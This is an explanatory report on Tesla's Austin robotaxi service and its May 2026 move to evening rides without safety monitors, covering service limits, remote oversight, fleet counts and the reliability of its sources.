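# Tesla's first evening robotaxi service in Austin without safety monitors, May 2026

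## How Tesla's robotaxi service works and what "unsupervised" means

Tesla Robotaxi is a ride-hailing service that the US carmaker Tesla runs with self-driving cars. It opened in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025. For the first seven months, a Tesla employee called a safety monitor rode in the front of each car to stop it or take over if it made a mistake. On 22 January 2026, Tesla began to offer rides in "a few" cars with no employee inside, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Those rides ended in mid-afternoon each day until 4 May 2026, when people in Austin saw them continue into the evening. How big a step that was depends on who still monitors the cars remotely and what limits Tesla had originally put on the service.

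### From the app to the drop-off

The steps on Tesla's *Robotaxi* support page resemble those of any ride-hailing app. The rider enters a destination inside the service area, looks at the fare and wait time, and confirms. When the car arrives, the rider checks the license plate, gets in, buckles up and taps "Start Ride". If the rider hasn't shown up after the car has waited seven minutes, Tesla may cancel the ride. On the way, the rider can change the temperature, play music, call Tesla support or ask the car to pull over.

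Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), a manual for police and other emergency crews, describes how the car behaves during and between rides. The car shifts into Park and flashes its hazard lights while passengers get in or out. Once they have taken their luggage and closed the doors, it drives empty to a charging station or parking lot and waits for the next booking. If its data connection or hardware has a problem, the hazard lights flash about twice as fast and the car tries to pull over at the nearest safe spot.

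In May 2026 the service used a version of the Model Y, Tesla's electric SUV, with an extra camera in the front grille. The two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, joined the Austin service in September. The Model Y uses eight cameras to view the road. A neural network, a program that learns from large numbers of examples instead of following hand-written rules, uses their images to control steering, braking and acceleration. Waymo, Tesla's main competitor, also uses radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing its own laser pulses and so needs no outside light.

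Tesla also sells driving software to car owners under the name Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite the name, the owner has to watch the road and stays responsible for the car. Electrek (2025), an electric-vehicle news site, reported that the Austin cars ran an updated version of this software, and Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) still presented FSD technology as the basis of the service. The robotaxi software therefore grew out of a product that needs human supervision, which a Tesla employee provided in place of the car's owner at the Austin launch.

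### Who can step in, and how fast

According to Electrek, during the summer of 2025 the safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat with a finger ready on a button that would stop the car. This safeguard depended on the monitor's reaction time. Futurism reported on a ride in which the robotaxi was pulling over to drop off its passenger while a UPS truck reversed into the same spot. The car kept going until the monitor tapped "Stop In Lane" on the touchscreen, which prevented a collision.

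But a monitor can do little from that seat except stop the car. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else* describes a car that could not turn left into a parking lot. The monitor had to get out in the middle of the road, get into the driver's seat and make the turn by hand. Electrek called the choice of seat "purely for optics", and it is right that monitors would have had more control behind the wheel. But it also acknowledged that the arrangement did not add much danger while the cars kept to slower surface streets.

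A monitor in the driver's seat can reach the wheel and both pedals, and so can steer around a problem or keep driving as well as stop. Tesla moved monitors there on 1 September 2025 for trips that included highways. The company called this a "self-imposed cautious first step" in a post that ArenaEV (2025) quoted. This strongly suggests that Tesla accepts the driver's seat is safer at high speed, where a car that stops in its lane is itself a hazard.

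When Tesla took the monitors out of its first few cars in January 2026, it sent other cars to accompany them. The Drive (2026) pointed to a rider's video that showed a car with monitors on board accompanying the robotaxi. Someone in a following car can watch how the robotaxi drives and get to it soon after it stops. But they can't reach its brake pedal or touchscreen while it is moving, so they are a much weaker safeguard in the last second before a crash than a person inside.

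The remaining forms of oversight work over a data link. In remote assistance, staff advise the car while its software keeps driving, whereas in teleoperation a person drives the car directly. Much of the public information about them comes from US Senator Edward J. Markey's February 2026 inquiry to seven companies. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, answered that its staff can only offer information or advice, and that the truck acts on it only when it can do so safely.

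Tesla's reply, dated 26 March 2026, describes a wider role for its remote staff, who work in Austin and in Palo Alto, California. They may advise the car or change its path. They can also send it single commands, such as to move a short distance forward or backward at low speed, go to a new destination, restart the system or lock a door. Tesla wrote that they step in only after a request for help from the car or a rider. Staff watch a queue of these requests, and internal software assigns each staff member to a car, so they cannot choose a car to view at will.

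Tesla did not tell Senator Edward J. Markey how long its signals take. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by his office, puts the average one-way delay at other companies at from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. The person at the other end then has to understand the scene and respond. Waymo told the senator that its exchanges take seconds from request to advice. That is fast enough for a car stopped at an unusual road closure but far too slow for one about to hit something, and Waymo wrote that it does not design its requests for avoiding collisions.

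It is unknown how much the cars rely on this help, because none of the seven companies would disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo did disclose that it has about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars, too few to watch every car all the time. Tesla named its two sites but didn't say how many people work there. Markey's office wrote that the public may therefore be right to doubt whether Tesla's cars are truly autonomous. The missing numbers aren't evidence of hidden human driving, but without them outsiders have only Tesla's word for how its help queue works.

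Tesla differs most from the others in its use of teleoperation. The company wrote in its letter that staff take direct control only as a last resort, in rare cases, to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. A remote operator can take over only at 2 mph or less (or only from a standstill, according to another passage), and the system then caps the speed at 10 mph. Waymo wrote that it uses no remote drivers. It has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but said it had never used it outside training.

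The low speed cap makes sense given the delay. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can be enough to make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels more than five meters at 40 mph and about 1.3 meters at 10 mph. A remote operator can still hit a fence or a parked car at 10 mph. Under these limits, only a person in the car can take over when a robotaxi makes a mistake in moving traffic.

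Tesla calls a ride "unsupervised" when no safety monitor or other Tesla employee is on board, in either front seat. Another car may still follow it. The ride also keeps the label if an operator helps when the car requests it, and presumably even if the operator drives the car out of a junction at a few miles an hour. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla's AI chief spoke in July 2026 of more than 380,000 unsupervised miles. He was counting miles without an employee in the car, and some of them may well have involved human help.

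"Unsupervised" is a more exact word than "autonomous". In its letter to Markey, Tesla wrote that it had run a "fully autonomous" service in Austin since June 2025, when the cars had a safety monitor in the front.

### The limits on the service

No self-driving system on the market works everywhere. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions (area, hours, weather and road types) in which a system should be able to drive without a human driver. The operator also decides how many cars to send out and who may ride in them. These are limits on the service rather than part of the design domain, but the operator can also adjust them one at a time. The table shows a hypothetical operator extending its hours in one scenario and opening its service to highways in another.

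| Limit | Starting service | Longer hours only | Highways only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | City center | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hours | 7 a.m. to 3 p.m. | 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. | Unchanged |
| Weather | Dry or light rain | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Road type | City streets | Unchanged | City streets and highways |
| Fleet size | 20 cars | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Who may ride | Invited adults | Unchanged | Unchanged |

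Longer hours or more cars can each be reported as an expansion, even though either change leaves five of the six limits in place. Longer hours mean driving in the dark, which is harder for a system that relies on cameras. Adding cars doesn't make any single trip harder, but the fleet drives more miles, which creates more chances for a rare failure.

Tesla has gradually loosened the limits it set on the service. The first invitations, according to Electrek, offered selected users rides from 6 a.m. to midnight with a monitor on board, and warned that bad weather might interrupt the service. Riders had to stay inside a geofence, the mapped boundary within which the cars pick up and drop off passengers, and the airports lay outside it. Tesla can also shrink the geofence temporarily. If police or firefighters report a closed road, the company blocks its cars from the surrounding 1,000 feet, according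 to its plan for first responders.

Some changes have nothing to do with driving, such as those to the minimum rider age. Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules*, in a copy from December 2025, barred children under 13. In March 2026 the company lowered the minimum age to 8 for children who ride with a parent or another authorized adult, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Robotaxis Go Family-Friendly* (2026). For the Cybercab, Tesla set it at 13 again in its September guide. An operator can also tighten human oversight while loosening another restriction. When Tesla opened highways to the service in September 2025, it put the monitor in a seat with more control for those trips.

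Tesla has not offered rides at all the hours when it says the robotaxi can drive itself. In the plan of 27 April 2026, one week before the evening rides in Austin, Tesla wrote that the car can do so "at all times of day and night". The plan included all public roads, from freeways to rural roads, along with light and moderate rain, fog and snow, but excluded flooding, heavy rain, icy roads and hurricane-strength winds. It referred readers to a separate web page for the actual hours of service. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025), dated 21 August 2025, had used the same words about night driving. Tesla was therefore already claiming that the cars could drive at night without a human when it was still ending its driverless rides in mid-afternoon. On 4 May, it became willing to use more of that claimed ability with passengers and no monitor.

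### "Unsupervised" and Level 4

The engineering association SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a human could drive). At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver has to watch throughout and be ready to take over. Tesla's *FSD (Supervised) Rideshare Terms of Service* places rides with a safety driver at this level and states that the car is not autonomous. At Level 4 the system does all the driving within the conditions it was designed for and brings the car to a safe stop by itself if something fails. Tesla claims Level 4 for the robotaxi. The level describes what the manufacturer designed the system to do, while "unsupervised" describes who is in the car on a given ride, so a ride in a Level 4 car can still be supervised. Tesla already claimed Level 4 in its August 2025 plan, five months before it offered the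 public a ride without a monitor. The plan also stated that nobody sits in the driver's seat while the car drives itself, but eleven days later Tesla put monitors in that seat for highway trips. Remote assistance is compatible with Level 4 because the software keeps driving, but during teleoperation the driver is a human. Manufacturers assign the level themselves, so "Level 4" in a Tesla document is a claim about the design, and the car's record on the road may or may not support it.

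## June 2025 to April 2026: from monitored rides to driverless rides by day

In January 2025, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors he felt confident about launching the Austin service in June with "no one in the car" (Fortune, 2025). Tesla launched it that June but put an employee in every car as a safety monitor.

### A monitor in every car

Tesla launched its Austin robotaxi service on Sunday, 22 June 2025, with 10 or 12 cars, according to *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee* (Condon, 2025). Tesla chose the riders, and several were influencers who streamed their trips online. *Tesla Launches Long-Promised Robotaxi Service for Select Riders* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports that riders paid a flat $4.20 and could request a car from 6 a.m. to midnight within several square miles of the city. Tesla also planned to keep the cars away from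 difficult intersections and would not carry anyone under 18 (Insurance Journal, 2025).

In late June the sun sets in Austin at about 8:30 p.m., so these hours included roughly three hours of darkness every night. Tesla's software therefore drove paying passengers after dark from the start, ten months before the evening rides of May 2026, although with a monitor on board.

Texas law does not seem to have required the monitor, who was most likely Tesla's own precaution. At the time, the state required little of driverless cars beyond cameras, insurance and obedience to traffic rules. A new law would add requirements on 1 September, and some state lawmakers asked Tesla to wait for it, according to Smart Cities Dive, but Tesla went ahead. The company did not answer when Smart Cities Dive asked what the monitor could do to prevent an accident.

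Riders' videos showed the cars making mistakes within days. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis face scrutiny after erratic driving caught on camera* (2025) describes a video in which a robotaxi entered a left-turn lane but went straight through the intersection. It then spent ten seconds in an opposing lane before swerving several times. The passenger, a money manager named Rob Maurer, said that no other vehicles were in sight and that it "wasn't a safety issue". Another robotaxi stopped suddenly in the road twice, possibly because of flashing police lights.

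Tesla had invited these riders, so they had little reason to make the cars look bad. A handful of clips aren't enough to calculate an error rate, but if a dozen cars made several such mistakes in a few days, the mistakes were clearly not very rare. Maurer's defense is also weak. The error was harmless that time because the road was empty. With oncoming traffic, the outcome would have depended on how quickly the car or the monitor reacted.

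The videos drew the attention of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that regulates vehicle safety. The agency said only that it was in contact with Tesla to gather information, though CBS News called this an investigation. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Robotaxi Incidents Draw Scrutiny From US Safety Agency* (2025) pointed out that such contacts often don't lead to a formal investigation. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA looks into possible defects afterwards rather than approving new driving systems in advance.

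On 1 July the head of NHTSA's defects office wrote to Tesla with questions about the service, including the size of the fleet. Tesla answered in meetings about four weeks later and asked the agency to keep its answers confidential. According to Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025), no public version of the answers was available. Outsiders therefore could not learn from the inquiry what had caused the errors or whether Tesla had fixed them.

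In July, a robotaxi carrying Joe Tegtmeyer, a Tesla influencer, made a more dangerous mistake. It tried to drive over a railroad crossing as a locomotive approached, and the monitor had to stop it. Elias Martinez, who hosts a site that tracks the performance of Tesla's software, told Fortune (2025) that the service was nowhere near safe enough to operate without monitors. The incident is good evidence that he was right about that summer's software, but much weaker evidence about the versions Tesla used six months later.

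### The move to a 2 a.m. closing time

In mid-September 2025 Tesla extended its hours, but reports differ on where. The news site Teslarati reported in *Tesla adjusts one key detail of Robotaxi operations in Austin* (2025) that the Austin service would run from 6 a.m. to 2 a.m. instead of closing at midnight. *Tesla extends Bay Area Robotaxi service hours to 2 am* (Odejide, 2025) described the same change for the San Francisco Bay Area, on the same date of 13 September. EVMagz also placed the change in the Bay Area, but dated the announcement to a Friday, which would be the 12th.

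The change most likely applied to both Austin and the Bay Area. The evidence is stronger for the Bay Area, since Odejide traced the change there to a post from Tesla's own AI account. Teslarati is the only source for Austin, but its report names the city and gives the old and new closing times, so a simple mix-up seems unlikely.

Tesla kept an employee on board during the extra hours in both places. California required a human driver, who sat at the wheel, and every Austin ride still had a monitor. So by autumn 2025 Tesla was willing to run its cars 20 hours a day, including the darkest hours, as long as someone was there to intervene.

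### Empty cars in December, passengers in January

In early December, according to The American Bazaar, Musk set a new deadline, promising that in about three weeks there would be robotaxis in Austin with nobody in them, "not even anyone in the passenger seat". He was speaking by video at an event held by his artificial intelligence company, xAI.

On 14 December people in Austin filmed Model Ys driving with both front seats empty. CleanTechnica's *Two Driverless Teslas Testing In Austin Caught On Camera* (2025) counted at least two cars by their license plates, neither carrying customers. NewsNation's *Tesla robotaxis now test driving in Austin without humans on board* (2025) quotes Musk's post confirming the sightings: "Testing is underway with no occupants in the car." InsideEVs reported that paying passengers still rode with a monitor. Ten days later Musk posted that he had ridden "all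 around Austin" in the passenger seat of a Tesla with no monitor, and described "perfect driving". EVBase (2025) reproduced the post along with one from Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, who had made a similar trip.

Testing the cars empty removed the risk to passengers but not to people nearby. In *Tesla Robotaxi spotted without a safety driver in Austin* (2025), Electrek objected that Tesla had released no data to justify even this step. It argued that the robotaxis had been crashing with monitors on board, and that the monitors had presumably prevented further crashes, so removing them would cause more incidents unless the software had improved a great deal. The reasoning is sound, but it leaves open whether the software had improved that much. Elluswamy later told investors that his team had worked through "a long tail of issues" by the end of the year, but he gave no figures, so nobody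 outside Tesla could check.

Musk's three weeks ended around New Year. On 22 January 2026 he announced that Tesla had "just started" robotaxi drives in Austin with no safety monitor in the car. Neither he nor Elluswamy gave a number, but Elluswamy said Tesla was starting with "a few" unsupervised vehicles among the monitored ones and that their share would grow (Claims Journal, 2026).

At first, other cars followed at least some of the unsupervised robotaxis. Tegtmeyer, the passenger from the railroad crossing, filmed two robotaxis, each with a black Tesla close behind, according to Electrek (2026). Electrek wrote that monitors were "undoubtedly" sitting in the following cars. The Drive relied on the same video, so its article is not independent evidence. The video is good evidence that cars followed those two robotaxis, but it can't show whether every unsupervised ride had an escort.

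On a call with investors on 28 January, Musk said that "as of maybe yesterday or so" Tesla no longer had "a chase car or anything like that", according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026). Elluswamy also said that the service was running without a "rear car". Together with the video, their remarks indicate that Tesla used following cars for roughly the first five days. The claim that Tesla then stopped rests on the two executives' word, and the exact date is unclear because Musk said "maybe".

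Passengers struggled to find an unsupervised car. Electrek's *Tesla’s ‘unsupervised’ Robotaxis vanish a week after pre-earnings announcement* (2026) reported that David Moss, a Tesla enthusiast, traveled to Austin to ride in one and took 42 robotaxi trips, all with a monitor. An ice storm that began on 24 January had also interrupted the service for two days. Electrek concluded that the announcement was "another marketing stunt", timed to lift the share price before Tesla reported its results on 28 January. The stock had risen by as much as 4% on the day of Musk's post.

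Moss's 42 monitored rides in a row rule out a large driverless fleet, which Tesla had not claimed to have, but they fit well with "a few" cars. If one ride in ten had been unsupervised and the app had assigned cars at random, he would have had only about a 1% chance of such a run. At one ride in fifty, the chance rises to 43%. Any trips he took late in the day would probably have had a monitor anyway if the mid-afternoon limit already applied.

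Musk said on the call that Tesla had picked the driverless trips more or less at random from its paid rides, and Elluswamy thought that "some customers" had taken one the week before. Fortune (2026) noted that it was unclear how many had done so by then. The suspicion about timing may be fair, since Tesla could have offered real driverless rides and still chosen the date to please investors. But the prediction that the rides would not return was wrong. By spring Electrek itself was counting between 4 and 12 unsupervised cars in Austin.

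### Driverless by day, monitored in the evening

For part of the day, a rider in Austin might get a car with empty front seats or one with a monitor. From mid-afternoon on, every car had a monitor. If the September 2025 closing time still applied, the monitored cars ran until 2 a.m., about eleven hours after the last driverless ride.

Most of what is known about this limit comes from Robotaxi Tracker, an independent website that counts Tesla's robotaxis from rider reports and sightings. When it announced the first evening rides on 4 May, it said that unsupervised operation in Austin had previously "ended mid-afternoon". Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi service in Austin achieves monumental new accomplishment* (2026) quotes the post and describes the cutoff as typical. Neither gives an exact time or a start date for the limit. The general claim is credible because riders would notice if they repeatedly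 failed to get a driverless car after a certain hour, but "mid-afternoon" may cover some day-to-day variation.

Most of the Austin fleet still had safety monitors. Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026) put the fleet at more than 40 cars in April, about a dozen of them driverless. Electrek's *Tesla launches ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston and Dallas with tiny geofences* gave a total of roughly 80 but noted that most were not on the road at the same time, which may explain the difference.

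Both also placed the remaining monitors in the driver's seat, where they had more control over the car. In January, Moss had already reported five rides in a row with the monitor there. Monitors once sat there only on highway trips, but it now seems to have become their usual seat.

Tesla gave no public reason for stopping the driverless rides in mid-afternoon. In January Musk said the rollout was slow because Tesla was being "very cautious" and wanted no injuries or serious accidents. He gave the example of a Los Angeles intersection with about 20 traffic lights where human drivers often crash. That example supports caution about where the cars drive, but it doesn't explain why Tesla limited driverless rides in Austin by time of day.

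Unsupervised service stopped at around 3 p.m., well before dark. The sun sets in Austin at about 6 p.m. in late January and about 8 p.m. in late April, so the cutoff left about three hours of daylight unused in winter and five in spring. Teslarati wrote that the limit had kept unsupervised service to "daylight hours", but if Tesla had only wanted to avoid the dark, it could have moved the cutoff later as the days grew longer, and there is no report that it did.

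Other factors probably contributed to the daytime limit. Tesla may have wanted to avoid the late-afternoon rush hour, when a stopped robotaxi blocks more people. The limit may also have matched a working shift, since driverless cars need remote staff on duty and someone nearby to collect a car that cannot continue. Both explanations are guesses that no source confirms.

The split let Tesla prepare for driverless evenings, because each time a monitor intervened after dark, the company could learn what might have happened without one. Elluswamy told investors that one purpose of the monitored fleet was to learn as much as possible before the unsupervised cars were ready, though his examples were practical problems such as charging. Tesla has not published how often its evening monitors intervened, which would be the most useful number for judging whether it was ready in May.

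### Dallas and Houston start without monitors

On Saturday, 18 April 2026, Tesla expanded the service to two more Texas cities, Dallas and Houston. It posted videos of Model Ys there with nobody in the front seats but did not disclose the fleet size or prices, according to Reuters' *Tesla Expands Full Robotaxi Service to Dallas, Houston* (2026). Riders' videos soon showed that the cars had no monitors, although Electrek had written on the day of the launch that it expected monitors, as in most of the Austin cars. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla rolls out robotaxi service in Dallas and Houston, without safety operators*, reported that both cities had skipped the monitored phase.

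The launches were tiny, with Alvarez citing early counts of about one active car per city. Some customers waited more than 20 minutes before they could book. One rider in Dallas paid $6.15 for a 2.25-mile trip, less than half of what Waymo would have charged. In Houston the service covered suburbs northwest of the center, and Axios counted two cars there three days after the launch. Its transportation correspondent, Joann Muller, called the rollout "pretty conservative" and noted that Tesla was due to report its quarterly results that Wednesday, much as it had been in January.

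The table compares the three cities in late April, using the counts from Axios and Alvarez and the hours from Teslarati.

| | Austin | Dallas | Houston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service area | 244 square miles | About 25 square miles | About 25 square miles |
| Cars without a monitor | About 12 | About 1 | 1 or 2 |
| Cars with a monitor | About 30 | None reported | None reported |
| Driverless rides | Until mid-afternoon | Into the evening | Into the evening |

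The last row has the weakest support. Teslarati wrote on 4 May that Dallas and Houston had offered unsupervised evening rides since they opened, but the Robotaxi Tracker post it quotes covers only Austin. Teslarati also did not say how late the cars ran. If the report is right, Tesla's first public evening rides without a monitor took place in Dallas and Houston, and Austin followed 16 days later.

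Tesla allowed driverless evening rides in Austin last, which is odd because it had driven passengers there at night for ten months and presumably knew the streets far better than those of the other two cities. Tesla has not explained the order, so any explanation is inference.

State rules are unlikely to explain why driverless rides ended earlier in the day in Austin than in Dallas and Houston, because all three cities are in Texas and Tesla's ride-hailing permit was valid statewide, according to TeslaMagz's *Tesla starts driverless ride service in Dallas and Houston* (2026). Software doesn't seem to explain the difference either. Musk told investors in April that Dallas and Houston used the "same" software, MarketBeat reported, presumably the same as in Austin. If so, Tesla already trusted that software to drive passengers in the evening without a safety monitor while it was still ending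 driverless rides in Austin in mid-afternoon.

The most plausible explanation is that Austin had monitored cars to fall back on, so customers there could still get a ride at 8 p.m. In Dallas and Houston, a 3 p.m. cutoff would have closed the whole service for the evening, which would have made the new service hard to sell to customers or investors.

The small zone and fleet probably helped too. With one or two cars in a zone a tenth as large as Austin's, Tesla could check most of the main roads after dark, and remote staff could give each car plenty of attention. But this can't be the full explanation, because Tesla could have drawn an equally small evening zone inside Austin and sent two cars there.

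Tesla may also have used the new cities as a trial before it changed the hours in Austin. The timing fits, but the trial would have lasted only 16 days. If each city had three cars out for five hours every evening, averaging 15 mph, they would have driven about 7,000 miles in total. That might be enough to reveal a fault that occurs every night, but far too little to reveal a rare and serious one.

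## 4 May 2026: what changed in Austin, and how it is known

On Monday, 4 May 2026, Robotaxi Tracker posted on X that Tesla's cars in Austin were "operating unsupervised in the evenings for the first time today". Teslarati embedded the post in an article it published the same day.

Tesla made no official announcement, according to Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Hits 29 Units Across Texas* (2026), a running news item from a shop that sells Tesla accessories. Tesla does publicize some steps. A month later, its robotaxi account announced that the whole Austin metro area was open to unsupervised cars, in a post quoted in Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026). But the company often says nothing, and in April it did not answer questions from Axios about the Houston launch. Its silence in May is therefore weak evidence either way.

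### Where the reports come from

Teslarati's article names no rider and cites no video, license plate or statement from Tesla. Its facts about that evening come from the embedded post, so it isn't independent evidence. Basenor wrote that riders and observers had confirmed the change, but didn't name them. It relied on X accounts that follow Tesla closely, including Sawyer Merritt's. Merritt took his fleet counts from Robotaxi Tracker, so all these reports may go back to that website.

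The date is slightly uncertain too. Basenor's list of sources includes what appears to be Merritt's post about night rides, time-stamped 00:23 UTC on 4 May, which was 7:23 p.m. on Sunday, 3 May, in Austin. If the date on Robotaxi Tracker's post is also in UTC, the first evening may have been 3 May.

### How Robotaxi Tracker gathers its data

Ethan McKanna, a 19-year-old engineering student at Texas A&M University, built Robotaxi Tracker after reverse-engineering Tesla's app, Electrek reported in December 2025. The site's *Methodology*, last updated on 11 April 2026, describes two main streams of data. People who spot a robotaxi send in its license plate with a photo, and riders log their trips with a screenshot. Administrators check these submissions before adding them to the site. Separately, a program checks Tesla's service from fixed points across Austin and records whether a car is available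 and how long the wait would be.

The evidence that Tesla began evening robotaxi service without safety monitors in Austin in May must come from people who saw or rode in an unsupervised car. The change can't be inferred from wait times, because monitored cars were already running in the evening and an eight-minute wait could be for either kind of car.

The number of people involved is unknown. The post gives no number of rides, so there could have been a dozen sightings or just one. The methodology does not explain how the site decides that a car is unsupervised. Administrators also delete the photos after approving them, so outsiders can't recheck the evidence.

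The site can only count cars and trips that someone reports, and it warns that the true fleet may be much larger. A sighting on 4 May proves that unsupervised cars were running in the evening by then, but not that they were doing so "for the first time", because an earlier trial with one or two cars could have gone unnoticed. Only a few unsupervised cars were on the road at any one time at the end of March, according to Electrek's *Tesla expands unsupervised ‘Robotaxi’ area in Austin* (2026). A sighting also cannot show how late the cars ran or whether remote staff helped them.

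Official figures offer a rough check on the tracker's counts. On 13 May the site listed 39 unsupervised cars in Texas, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service To Whole Austin Metro Area* (2026). Tesla's first official registration, on 28 May, had 42 vehicles, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). Those counts are close, but the site was much less accurate in August, when some of McKanna's data was lagging. It showed 28 active unsupervised cars across Texas and Florida when he identified 54 in Austin alone, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*.

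The Next Web also disclosed that McKanna, who runs the main independent count, spent the summer of 2026 as an intern on Tesla's Robotaxi team. The internship is relevant to his independence, but it is no reason to think the May post was false.

Tesla very likely began evening robotaxi service without safety monitors in Austin on 4 May 2026. Anyone in the city with the app could have tried to order a car that evening, and Tesla's critics were following the service closely, so a false report would have been easy to expose. There is much less evidence of how many cars took part and how late they ran.

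### What Tesla lifted and what it kept

Tesla loosened two safeguards at about the same time. It let unsupervised rides continue past mid-afternoon, and it took the monitors out of about four more Austin cars. By Basenor's count, the number of unsupervised cars in the city rose from 21 to 25 on 4 May. The fleet as a whole did not grow, because Tesla had already been using the four cars with monitors.

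The count of four is somewhat uncertain. Basenor wrote that the Texas total had jumped from 29 to 36 after Tesla added four cars, but that is an increase of seven. Its update from the day before gives 32, which fits an increase of four, so the 29 was probably out of date. The figure of 25 also covers cars seen without a monitor at some point, and some of them may not have been working that evening.

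| Limit in Austin | Before 4 May | After 4 May |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of unsupervised rides | Until mid-afternoon | Into the evening, end time unknown |
| Cars seen without a monitor | 21 | 25 |
| Geofence for the whole service | About 245 square miles | Unchanged until 3 June |
| Zone for unsupervised cars | Part of the geofence | No change reported until 3 June |
| Monitors in other cars | Yes | Yes, until about August |
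| Remote staff | Yes | Yes |
| Unsupervised highway trips | None reported | None reported |
| Weather | No heavy rain, ice or flooding | No change reported |

Tesla used two boundaries in Austin. The outer one applied to all robotaxis and had not changed since 26 October 2025, according to a Teslarati report that CleanTechnica quoted. Unsupervised cars were limited to a smaller zone inside it, which Tesla enlarged in March. Quartz (2026), citing Electrek, described this zone as a small portion of South Austin and wrote that it lasted until the June expansion. Customers outside that zone therefore couldn't get a driverless ride on the evening of 4 May.

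Basenor also cited an estimate from the Whole Mars Catalog account on X that unsupervised cars covered less than 300 square miles in all of Texas. Dallas and Houston accounted for about 50 of those. That leaves up to about 250 for Austin, an upper limit too high to show how small the inner zone was.

Other Austin cars kept their monitors for about three more months. McKanna told The Verge in August that there had seemingly been no monitored rides "for a couple weeks now", according to The Next Web. Tesla also kept its remote staff. Electrek wrote in March that remote monitoring appeared to have replaced the cars that once followed the robotaxis, though it could not say how closely anyone was watching.

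The limits on highways and weather are the hardest to document. Tesla had offered monitored highway trips in Austin since September 2025, but Teslarati still listed highways and more varied weather among the possible next steps for unsupervised cars. That suggests they were off limits in early May, but doesn't prove that Tesla had a rule against them. CleanTechnica reported that the unsupervised service area did not include the airport or Interstate 35, the main highway through Austin, until June. The best evidence on weather is the list of exclusions in Tesla's April plan for first responders.

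Teslarati claims that Dallas and Houston already had driverless evening service, but Basenor said it was unclear whether either city would get it. Neither outlet gives a source, so Austin may have been the first of the three.

### How much of the added time was dark

Evening service can start before dark, so it is a different claim from night service. Sunset in Austin on 4 May was at about 8:10 p.m., calculated from the city's latitude and longitude. If its time stamp is right, Merritt's post about night rides went out about 45 minutes before sunset.

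No source gives the time the unsupervised rides ended that evening, so the table compares three possible closing times. It uses 3 p.m. as the old cutoff.

| Unsupervised rides end at | Time added | Time after sunset | Share after sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 p.m. | 5 hours | None | 0% |
| 10 p.m. | 7 hours | 1 hour 50 minutes | 26% |
| 2 a.m. | 11 hours | 5 hours 50 minutes | 53% |

Robotaxi Tracker's wording would fit a service that stopped at 8 p.m., even though none of the added hours would be dark. With a 10 p.m. close, about a quarter of the added time comes after sunset, and with a 2 a.m. close, slightly more than half. Because it stays fairly light for a while after sunset, darkness can instead be counted from the end of civil twilight, at about 8:35 p.m. That leaves roughly 1 hour 25 minutes of dark time with the 10 p.m. close and 5 hours 25 minutes with the 2 a.m. close. A cutoff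 an hour earlier or later than 3 p.m. would change the percentages but not the number of dark hours.

Sources disagree about the closing time of the service as a whole, and their accounts include monitored cars, so they don't establish when evening rides without safety monitors began. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Hours Cut to 10 PM* (2026) reports that the 2 a.m. close lasted until August 2026. Robotaxi Tracker dates a switch to round-the-clock service in Austin to 11 December 2025. It checks the app automatically, so its date deserves some weight, but all-night service in December is hard to reconcile with a 2 a.m. close the next summer unless Tesla cut the hours in between.

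Unsupervised cars probably stopped running closer to 10 p.m. than 2 a.m. When Tesla moved the closing time to 10 p.m. in August, Basenor described the cut as a way to reduce monitored rides, which implies that many late rides still had a monitor three months after the May change. This is Basenor's own explanation; Tesla gave none. If it is right, the May change added at most about two hours of darkness a night, and would have added less as sunset moved later toward midsummer.

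Basenor wrote that observers had confirmed unsupervised cars "after dark", and Teslarati discussed headlight glare and dim streets at length, so some driving in the dark seems likely. But Robotaxi Tracker, the one source either of them cites, claimed only that the cars ran in the evening.

### Teslarati's larger claims

The launch on 4 May could show only that Tesla was willing to start unsupervised evening service in Austin, because the cars had no public record of such driving there. Although it is not a test result, the decision is some evidence of confidence inside the company, which had watched monitored cars drive in the city at night for ten months. Teslarati argued that consistent unsupervised driving after sunset "validates the robustness" of Tesla's software, and it might after enough driving.

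Such a record builds up slowly. Suppose five unsupervised cars are out for two dark hours each night and average 15 mph. Together they would drive 150 miles a night, or about 4,500 miles in a month. Even with no crashes, that would only be enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, a crash rate worse than one per 1,500 miles (the standard statistical rule is to divide the distance by three). With all 25 cars out every night, the figure would improve to one per 7,500 miles. Many American drivers cover more than that in a year without a crash.

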